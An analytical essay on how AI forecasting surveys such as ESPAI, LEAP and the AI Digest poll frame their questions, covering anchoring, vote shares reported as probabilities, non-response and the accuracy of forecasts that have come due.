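SAR turns a vague idea into a choice that a company's managers could recognise, though they would probably never face it in that form. All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

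Readers can infer something about takeoff speed from these forecasts without subtracting medians. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything should also beat them at AI research, so SAR should come no later than TED-AI. Neither had arrived when the post appeared, less than 14 months before 2028, so if TED-AI arrives before 2028, the two stages would be less than 14 months apart. Each forecaster's probability of TED-AI before 2028 is therefore a minimum for their probability of a gap that short. Even the most cautious forecaster gives such a gap at least a 35% chance.

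The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

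Future surveys would do better to ask for estimates like this than to use the word "explosive". Respondents could forecast how much AI will speed up AI progress in each of the next five years, and researchers could compare the answers with later estimates. The questions would need to define the speedup carefully. Lifland and colleagues warn that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. METR's wide range also shows that researchers can measure the present speed only roughly.

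The post is weak evidence of opinion beyond its own authors. They are a few colleagues who share a model, and they reached their dates largely by extrapolating from the same recent data. The post's full title says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027, but a compiler who listed that year for the singularity would be recording a date for SAR, which is closer to the start of an explosion than to its end.

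### One forecast, four answers

The choice of starting point can matter as much as the choice of words. Imagine a researcher who expects AI to take over nearly all research and development in 2030, technological progress to become more than ten times faster by 2032, HLMI in 2033 and machines vastly better than humans in 2034. This is a fast takeoff by almost any standard, but the researcher's answers would look inconsistent:

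| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: vastly better AI within two years of HLMI? | Yes | It takes one year |
| ESPAI: explosive progress within two years of HLMI? | Unclear | Progress sped up before HLMI |
| ESPAI: is the argument broadly correct? | Yes | Progress speeds up within two years of AI doing nearly all research |
| METR pilot: threefold speed-up before 2029? | No | Everything happens later |

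The "unclear" answer matters because many people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will begin with automated AI research, well before machines can do every physical job. Most of the acceleration may be over by the time HLMI exists, so these people could give a low probability of a further jump after HLMI, and an analyst would count them as sceptics.

A takeoff question needs a starting event, a finishing event and a rate that respondents can compare with something, such as progress in the past year. It should let respondents give the number of years between the two events that they think has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being enough, because asking only about 2 and 30 years misses almost everything of interest in between. If the survey also asks the same people when they expect the starting event, analysts can check whether those who expect it soon also expect a fast takeoff.

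## How scenarios, examples and scales inside a question suggest answers

Instead of asking about "explosive" progress, a survey can describe several futures in detail and ask which one the world will resemble. Respondents then don't have to guess what a vague word means. But the descriptions also show them what the survey's authors consider slow or fast, and that may influence their answers. LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, offered three scenarios for the end of 2030:

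| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a workable new solution to a hard problem | Rapid improvements to things such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
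| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Can do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Can do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing too |

Respondents had to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. The question was, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

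### Does the slowest scenario pull answers upwards?

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the survey's slow scenario describes something close to AGI. None of the options allows for AI that barely improves. The concern is *anchoring*, where a number or example in a question pulls answers towards it. Someone who expects stagnation might see so much progress labelled "slow", conclude that their own view is eccentric, and adjust it.

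Bouchard's most specific evidence is about robots. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism expected one in about 2035. Both dates are later than the 2030 date in the slow scenario. But the robots in that scenario are slower than people and need occasional guidance, so they could arrive years before a reliable, general one.

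Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" covers slower and faster worlds too. A panelist who expects no progress by 2030 would still choose "slow", the closest of the three. Murphy added that more scenarios would make the survey more tiring, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Other questions cover the extremes, including one that uses the Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that credit cards are at level 7 on this scale and the rise of humans is at level 10. That question allows a much wider range of outcomes, but it is about AI's effect on society by 2040, so it can't show what panelists expect AI to be able to do in 2030.

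The wording "best matching" makes clear how a sceptic should answer, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, because the sceptic still reads a long description of impressive machines under the heading "slow".

In software, AI has since gone well beyond the slow scenario. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

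The slow scenario therefore didn't set too high a minimum for software, although it may have for robots. Even a realistic minimum can influence answers. If the scenario led a sceptic to a more accurate forecast, the published average would still partly reflect the scenario writers' expectations instead of the panel's beliefs.

An experiment could measure this by showing a random half of the panel the existing slow scenario and the other half one in which AI hardly improves after 2025. The moderate and rapid scenarios would stay the same. Changing the slow scenario could reasonably move votes between "slow" and "moderate", but a consistent respondent should expect almost the same vote for "rapid" in both versions. A clear difference in the expected vote for "rapid" would be evidence of anchoring.

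LEAP showed everyone the same version, so nobody knows whether there is an effect or how large it is. Bouchard makes this point against a reader who thought the results looked unbiased. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was including framing tests and would share more about them, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

### A vote share reported as a chance

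The institute also wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would vote for that scenario. This mismatch would exist whatever the scenarios contained.

Bouchard illustrates the difference with a hypothetical survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Volcanologists will hardly disagree, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%, so neither answer gives the person's probability of an eruption.

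However, the best answer depends on how the survey scores forecasts. According to the pseudonymous blogger titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so a miss twice as large is penalized four times as much. The best answer is then the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is. For the person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely, that average is also 51%.

Vote shares therefore work best for the volcano, provided that respondents know and follow the scoring rule. Most people would probably just predict the more likely result. AI progress also differs from an eruption because experts can choose different descriptions of the same world. If AI outperforms every programmer in 2030 but robots still can't load a dishwasher, reasonable panelists could vote for any of the three scenarios.

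Titotal separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked about the percentage. Its report described this in a footnote as a question about the panel's choice, but presented the result in the main text as the chance of rapid progress itself.

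The differences can be large. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They give a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their overall probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. More than a third of that comes from cases where the panel is wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to vote shares. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise. Under squared-error scoring, the best answer is

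*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Solving for *p* gives (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). If one person answered 23%, their probability of rapid progress could be any of these:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, the answer equals the probability because that row assumes a panel that never disagrees or makes a mistake. LEAP didn't ask respondents how they expected the panel to vote in each kind of world, so nobody can tell which row is closest to their beliefs.

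Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question. So the published average probably mixes vote shares with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

### Why ask what other people will say?

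A *metaprediction* like this one lets the institute score forecasters and reward the accurate ones. Experts may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the votes in 2030. A reader of titotal's post also suggests that respondents may be more candid about an unpopular view when asked about other people, because they don't have to present it as their own.

Ezra Karger, who also worked on LEAP, defends asking panelists to predict how the panel will vote. He imagines a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argues that asking Bob how his colleagues will vote separates his fixed opinion from his forecast of the panel. Titotal replies that a single number can't separate the two. Someone who forecasts that half the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel, or might think its members vote at random.

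People's own views may also affect what they expect others to say. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the danger. Some researchers' guesses about others' answers were also far off in the 2024 survey on machine experience. Asking people to predict others' answers can help identify who understands a panel, but it is a poor substitute for asking people what they themselves believe.

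Titotal would first ask panelists for their own probability for each scenario, which nobody could score. Panelists would then estimate how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would agree with them if progress were rapid. The institute could eventually score the estimates of the most common choice, and could score the estimates of agreement if progress does turn out to be rapid. The answers would also show whether a panelist doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts that the panel would agree if it were.

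### The correction and later surveys

The institute quickly agreed to add the "best matching" qualification. By 2 December 2025, after titotal had taken up the argument about vote shares, the institute had also corrected the report and its announcement. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

Karger accepted that the criticism was useful but didn't think it affected the results much, since each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal agrees that it doesn't overturn the report, which covered 18 questions. The report used the 23% to show that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, and that contrast holds under every assumption in the table above. But it is still a mistake to quote the 23% as a probability. The announcement cited the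 figure twice, and it was the survey's closest answer to whether AI would transform the world by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the scenarios differently in a survey of economists and other groups that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. They also reminded respondents that they might be uncertain both about AI's capabilities and about how much experts would disagree. This wording fixes most of the problem, because the answers are now probabilities. But they are still probabilities of what a panel would most commonly choose, and the institute's summary of the results, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), omits this when it reports that economists gave rapid progress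 a 14% chance.

The new question introduced another possible anchor by showing respondents LEAP's preliminary averages. The economists' own averages were similar for one scenario but not for the other two:

| Scenario | LEAP average shown to respondents | Economists' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 29.8% | 38.6% |
| Moderate | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Rapid | 22.3% | 14.0% |

The economists clearly didn't just copy the averages they were shown, but they might have moved towards them. The close match for moderate progress could be a sign of that or a coincidence. Comparing their answers with those of a randomly chosen group that didn't see the averages would have shown which.

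A comparison with LEAP's February 2026 wave can't settle it either. Economists gave the rapid scenario a median of 20% in LEAP and 10% in the new survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and timing could explain the gap, and nobody randomly assigned economists to one survey or the other.

More recently, LEAP has used scenarios as assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a wave in which panelists estimated risks under particular levels of AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, in which experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. This is a better use for such scenarios because respondents accept the scenario and forecast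 what would follow, so the list doesn't have to include every possible future and nobody has to turn votes into probabilities.

### Extinction at 5% or 1 in 15 million

A few examples may have changed answers far more in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the Persuasion Tournament and reported in 2023. The respondents were 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100.

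In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten probabilities for comparison. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

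The follow-up introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so it can't show which mattered more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "1 in 20" risk more alarming than a 5% risk, so they might choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same level of worry, but probably not one 750,000 times lower. The examples seem more likely to explain most of the drop, particularly since the new median was close to the odds of becoming president.

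Researchers could separate the two causes by showing some people the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and giving others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. An employee of the institute said in the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, because most already had considered views, and among superforecasters, because they are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up tested only the public.

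Katja Grace discusses the result in AI Impacts' methodology FAQ because ESPAI's median answers about human extinction or something similarly bad are 5% or 10%. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. She adds that even if the effect were common, the lower numbers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

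Her point about rounding works against the idea that people have a tiny probability in mind and express it badly, but it is less convincing if they have no number in mind. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely could choose 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1 in 15 million after reading about lightning and presidents, without misreporting anything. Answers from people who had thought about the subject are better evidence that researchers' views are more stable than this, although people who already worry about AI may also think about it more.

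For dates, the experiment matters mainly at the early end of the curve. Suppose a respondent in the fixed-years format gives human-level AI a 1% chance within 5 years, 20% within 20 and 60% within 50. If the examples about lightning and presidents led this person to change the 1% to 1 in a million, the five-year probability would be 10,000 times lower, but the median would stay at 42.5 years, where a straight line between the other two points crosses 50%.

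The examples in a question about dates could shift the median answer. A survey might mention that less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb, or that researchers have pursued fusion power since the 1950s. Both are fair comparisons, but they suggest very different waits. Leaving examples out is safer unless the survey shows different ones to randomly assigned groups.

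### Scales and stated dates

Examples and scales don't always have large effects. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt asked people to forecast the results of three development economics studies. They randomly varied the size of the reference values, the units, whether people typed a number or moved a slider, and how far the slider extended. Most of these changes had little effect, but forecasts were higher when the slider was wider. If the same is true of dates, a slider that ends in 2300 will produce later answers than one that ends in 2100, apart from any effect of how closely the years are spaced.

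The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a much more direct suggestion by telling people when AI would arrive. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, as UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

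The stated dates differed by up to 34 years but had little effect on when people expected automation to happen, or on their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found modestly more worry about unemployment than in the group that hadn't. Of the three, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the group that read no date. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a date two years away. But a significant result in one group and not in the others doesn't show that reading 2060 worried people more than reading 2026 did.

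If the anchoring effect were strong, the 2026 group's estimates would have been much earlier than the 2060 group's. They weren't, perhaps partly because most people know their own work well and can judge whether a machine will soon do it. People have much less to go on when they estimate the chance of human extinction.

The way a suggestion is presented may also affect how much it influences answers. Readers can recognize a date attributed to experts as a claim and reject it. They may not notice that a list of scenarios or the end of a slider suggests an answer, because it looks like a neutral part of the form. An experiment could test this by telling one random group that experts expect AGI by 2040 and giving another group a slider with 2040 at its midpoint and no comment.

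## Judging how far the answers can be trusted

Readers can check a finished survey even though they can't rerun it with a different slider or a new list of examples. They can look at who answered, whether the same people say similar things when asked again, whether any respondent's answers contradict one another, and whether the respondents' shorter-term forecasts came true.

### Who answered

People close to AI safety give much earlier dates than AI researchers in general. The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and other threats to humanity. In a survey there in February 2026, 59 participants agreed to make public their answers about when AGI would arrive. The middle half of their median dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. In ESPAI's 2023 round, combining the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half ran from about 2045 to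 after 2120.

Readers who compared these results on a forum disagreed about why they differed. One attributed the difference to the definition, since ESPAI's covers "all" tasks or occupations and the summit's survey used a more practical 90%. Another thought it came mostly from surveying different people. We can't tell from these surveys who is right, because the summit's participants and ESPAI's researchers each saw only their own survey's wording. More than two years of AI progress also separate the two surveys.

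Either explanation could be enough by itself. Gruetzemacher's respondents doubled their forecast when the threshold rose from 90% of tasks to 99%, so changing the definition can move dates a long way within one group. Surveying a different group can have a similarly large effect, even if the definition stays the same. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, around the start of 2025. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

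These enthusiasts read the same definition of HLMI as the ESPAI researchers. Half of the enthusiasts expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Among the ESPAI researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities in 2023, the median year for a 50% chance was 2043. The gap can't come from the definition, though some of it may come from the year or so between the surveys.

A fairly small experiment could measure the effects of both the definition and the group answering. It would give each definition to a random half of the safety specialists and a random half of the general researchers, which produces four dates instead of two. Safety specialists' dates for AGI are decades earlier than other researchers', but until someone runs this experiment, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the people and how much from the wording.

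The summit's participants may also have been unsure of their dates despite the narrow range, since people who read the same arguments can settle on similar medians while each remains very uncertain. In a January 2026 forecast, for instance, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

### The 85% who didn't reply

ESPAI tries to survey a whole profession, so non-response matters more than it does for a newsletter poll. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections from researchers invited in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, partly because some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. If many sceptics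 did the same, the survey lost the people most likely to answer "never".

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply either, because she generally ignores strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior people and people keen to be heard are more likely to respond. She also objects that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, objecting that the questions about extinction never specified how it would happen. A higher response rate wouldn't address that objection.

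Katja Grace replied to criticisms of this kind in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Grace mainly argues that most people couldn't have decided whether to respond based on their views, because the invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. Roughly 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question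 answered it.

The figures on drop-outs are convincing. In Grace's worst case for the extinction questions, the least worried 5% left early and another 5% skipped the question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still a 5% chance of extinction. The possible effect of people who never began the survey has no such limit. If all of them expected HLMI after 2100, the true median would be after 2100 whatever the respondents answered.

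The effect of a given amount of selective refusal can still be calculated. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts that the share is so high. That would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of these people gave HLMI no chance of ever arriving, and the respondents fairly represented everyone else, the true curve would be 91.5% as high as the published one. It would therefore reach 50% where the published curve reaches about 55%. A straight line between the published dates for 50% (2047) and 80% (2110) puts that point at about 2057, ten years later than the published date for 50%. That is a substantial error, but it requires an extreme assumption, and changing the answer format alone moves the date by 17 years.

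The team also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Even if their dates averaged 20 years later than men's, correcting for their lower response rate would move the overall average by about eight months. People whose first degrees were from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date earlier, whereas critics of the survey usually suspect that its dates are biased early.

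The 2019 survey gives some support to Mitchell's suspicion. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much researchers publish and how often they are cited) than non-respondents, and were more likely to work at universities. The response rate also overstates how many people supplied the survey's dates. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20%) responded, but 214 of those didn't answer the forecasting questions, perhaps partly because a technical error left some questions out of some copies. Another 12 gave probabilities that fell over time, and two typed unintelligible text. Excluding them all, the dates come from 296 people, or 11% of those invited.

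Grace's best evidence that worried respondents did not dominate the results concerns the extinction estimates. Only about 10% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. When her team kept only the people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%. Publishing the HLMI date for the same subset would be just as useful, since enthusiasm for AI could plausibly affect the date estimates more than the extinction estimates.

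### The same people, asked again

People with a settled view should give about the same answer when asked again, unless they have learned something in between. Zhang and colleagues tested this by writing to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 to earlier answers. The pooled HLMI date for those 49 people was 14 years later than it had been in 2016, but with so few people the change could easily be chance.

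The survey's new respondents gave a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when analysed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues read this as consistency, but the new respondents were dating an easier version of HLMI, which should have had an earlier date if researchers' views hadn't changed. The similar dates therefore hint that expectations moved later between 2016 and 2019, as the 49 returning researchers' answers also suggest.

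ESPAI's later rounds asked new samples the same question, and the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested this shift among people who gave years for fixed probabilities and found it very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The 2023 round also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

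ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and a large change after important news doesn't make the answers unreliable. But the date had moved by only one year in the previous six, when language models went from a minor research topic to writing fluent prose. Researchers who followed the field had seen much of the relevant progress by August 2022. The sudden change in 2023 suggests that many of them hadn't thought through what that progress meant for the long-run question until the rest of the world started talking about it.

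The forecast dates for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average move was one year. Measured as a share of the wait, researchers still revised their distant forecasts more than their near ones, but by far less than the thirteenfold difference in years. About 14 months passed between the rounds, so if a task was ten years away in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, it was about 7.8 years away in 2023, a wait 22% shorter. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or 35%.

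LEAP has the largest group of people who answered the same question twice, although the question wasn't about dates. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the two rounds of answers for 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

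We can't tell much about individual stability from the 74% unless we also know how widely the answers were spread, because one level is a large distance on this scale. Suppose a panel's expected levels were spread evenly between 7 and 9. If its members forgot their first answers and drew new ones at random from the same range, 75% would still land within one level of their first answers.

Over nine months, 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. All of them had watched the same progress in AI, and hardly anyone thinks it was slower than expected. Some of the 11% may have had good reasons, such as new doubts about whether companies will use what AI can do. But much of the movement in both directions is probably noise, which averages out across the group but remains in any single expert's quoted answer.

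### Answers that contradict each other

A person's answers can be stable but still impossible. The most thorough attempt to catch impossible answers was in the 2026 survey of economists and other groups that reused LEAP's three scenarios. Respondents forecast things such as economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then overall, without assuming a particular scenario. The team ran seven checks, emailed everyone whose answers failed any of them, and invited them to correct mistakes. People who spent substantial time reviewing their answers could earn another $50, and nobody had to change an answer they believed.

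Only one check could lead to someone's answers being removed. If a respondent expects growth of 2%, 2.5% or 4% depending on the scenario, their overall forecast has to lie between 2% and 4%. If they answered 5% and didn't correct it, their growth forecasts for that year were removed.

This test is lenient. Suppose the same respondent gives the scenarios chances of 40%, 45% and 15%. Their overall forecast should then be about 2.5% (0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 4), but an answer of 3.9% would stay in the results. A separate check compared the overall forecast with this weighted average, but it flagged only gaps more than five times as large as the forecast.

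The charts of growth forecasts show what the corrections and removals did together:

| Group | People before | People after | Growth to 2030 if AI progress is rapid, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The medians became slightly more cautious, and the overall forecasts changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. A few forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force became slightly more extreme. Yet the public sample lost about a third of its respondents, while the economists' sample lost less than a tenth. Evidently a group's median can barely change even when many answers are muddled, as long as those answers don't lean strongly in one direction. The same number of muddled answers would do more damage to a mean, or to any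 claim about what individual members of the public believe.

Similar checks would suit surveys about dates, where a person might give HLMI a 90% chance by 2100 and also a 30% chance of never happening. An email pointing out the contradiction would probably produce a better answer than any adjustment an analyst could make later. But these checks wouldn't catch the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, because ESPAI assigns each person to only one of the two questions, so the groups can disagree even if every respondent is consistent.

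How a question is asked can also create tension between one group's answers. In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast AI's *time horizon*, METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can do, judged by how long they take skilled people. LEAP asked about tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. When asked what year the horizon would reach 8 hours, the median expert gave an even chance of 2030 or earlier. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 by then requires doubling only every two and a half to three years.

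Someone could coherently expect progress to slow that much at the end of 2026. These are also group medians, so the same expert need not have given both. But the question format may have contributed, because panelists estimated a number for a given date in one question and a date for a given number in the other, much like ESPAI's two formats. Checking each panelist's pair of answers would show whether panelists actually expect the slowdown or the questions produced it.

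Some contradictions arise because respondents don't read the survey's background notes. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents forecast AI's average score on the RE-Bench research tasks. Each task has a maximum score, and the notes gave enough information to calculate that the average can't exceed about 1.82. Epoch AI found that some respondents forecast a higher score, and judged from their written reasons that they probably hadn't considered the limit.

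### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet, but the same people have often forecast nearer things. The AI Digest's respondents predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
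| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

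This is a good record on benchmarks for a group that most people would call extreme. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasts for revenue and public opinion missed by more, and in opposite directions, so the group didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate AI's importance.

The revenue forecast also shows that a survey can mislead people who reason well. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast was 3.4 times the total they saw. The same growth applied to the correct total would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The outdated figure can therefore explain around two-fifths of the shortfall, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

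LEAP's panel was further off on benchmarks, as GPT-5.2's early score of 33% on hard programming problems showed. But according to a note in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, this test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved three between them, none more than one. By the usual statistical formula, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low, but the test was too small to measure the error precisely.

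Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In LEAP, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

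That allows a rough comparison between groups. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's typical respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The junior enthusiasts from the newsletter did better than the carefully recruited panel, even though the panel had more recent information. This is only one benchmark, but it is a reason not to dismiss a sample merely because its members are enthusiasts.

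LEAP's forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. Experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Todd had forecast 6 hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

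METR's latest headline figure, up to 27 hours in November 2026, shouldn't be compared with these forecasts, because it is the length of task that public models complete half the time, and METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, because it requires more reliability on the same work. Dividing 27 by 3.4 to conclude that the experts were wrong by a factor of eight would repeat the mistake of reading a 90% date as a 50% date.

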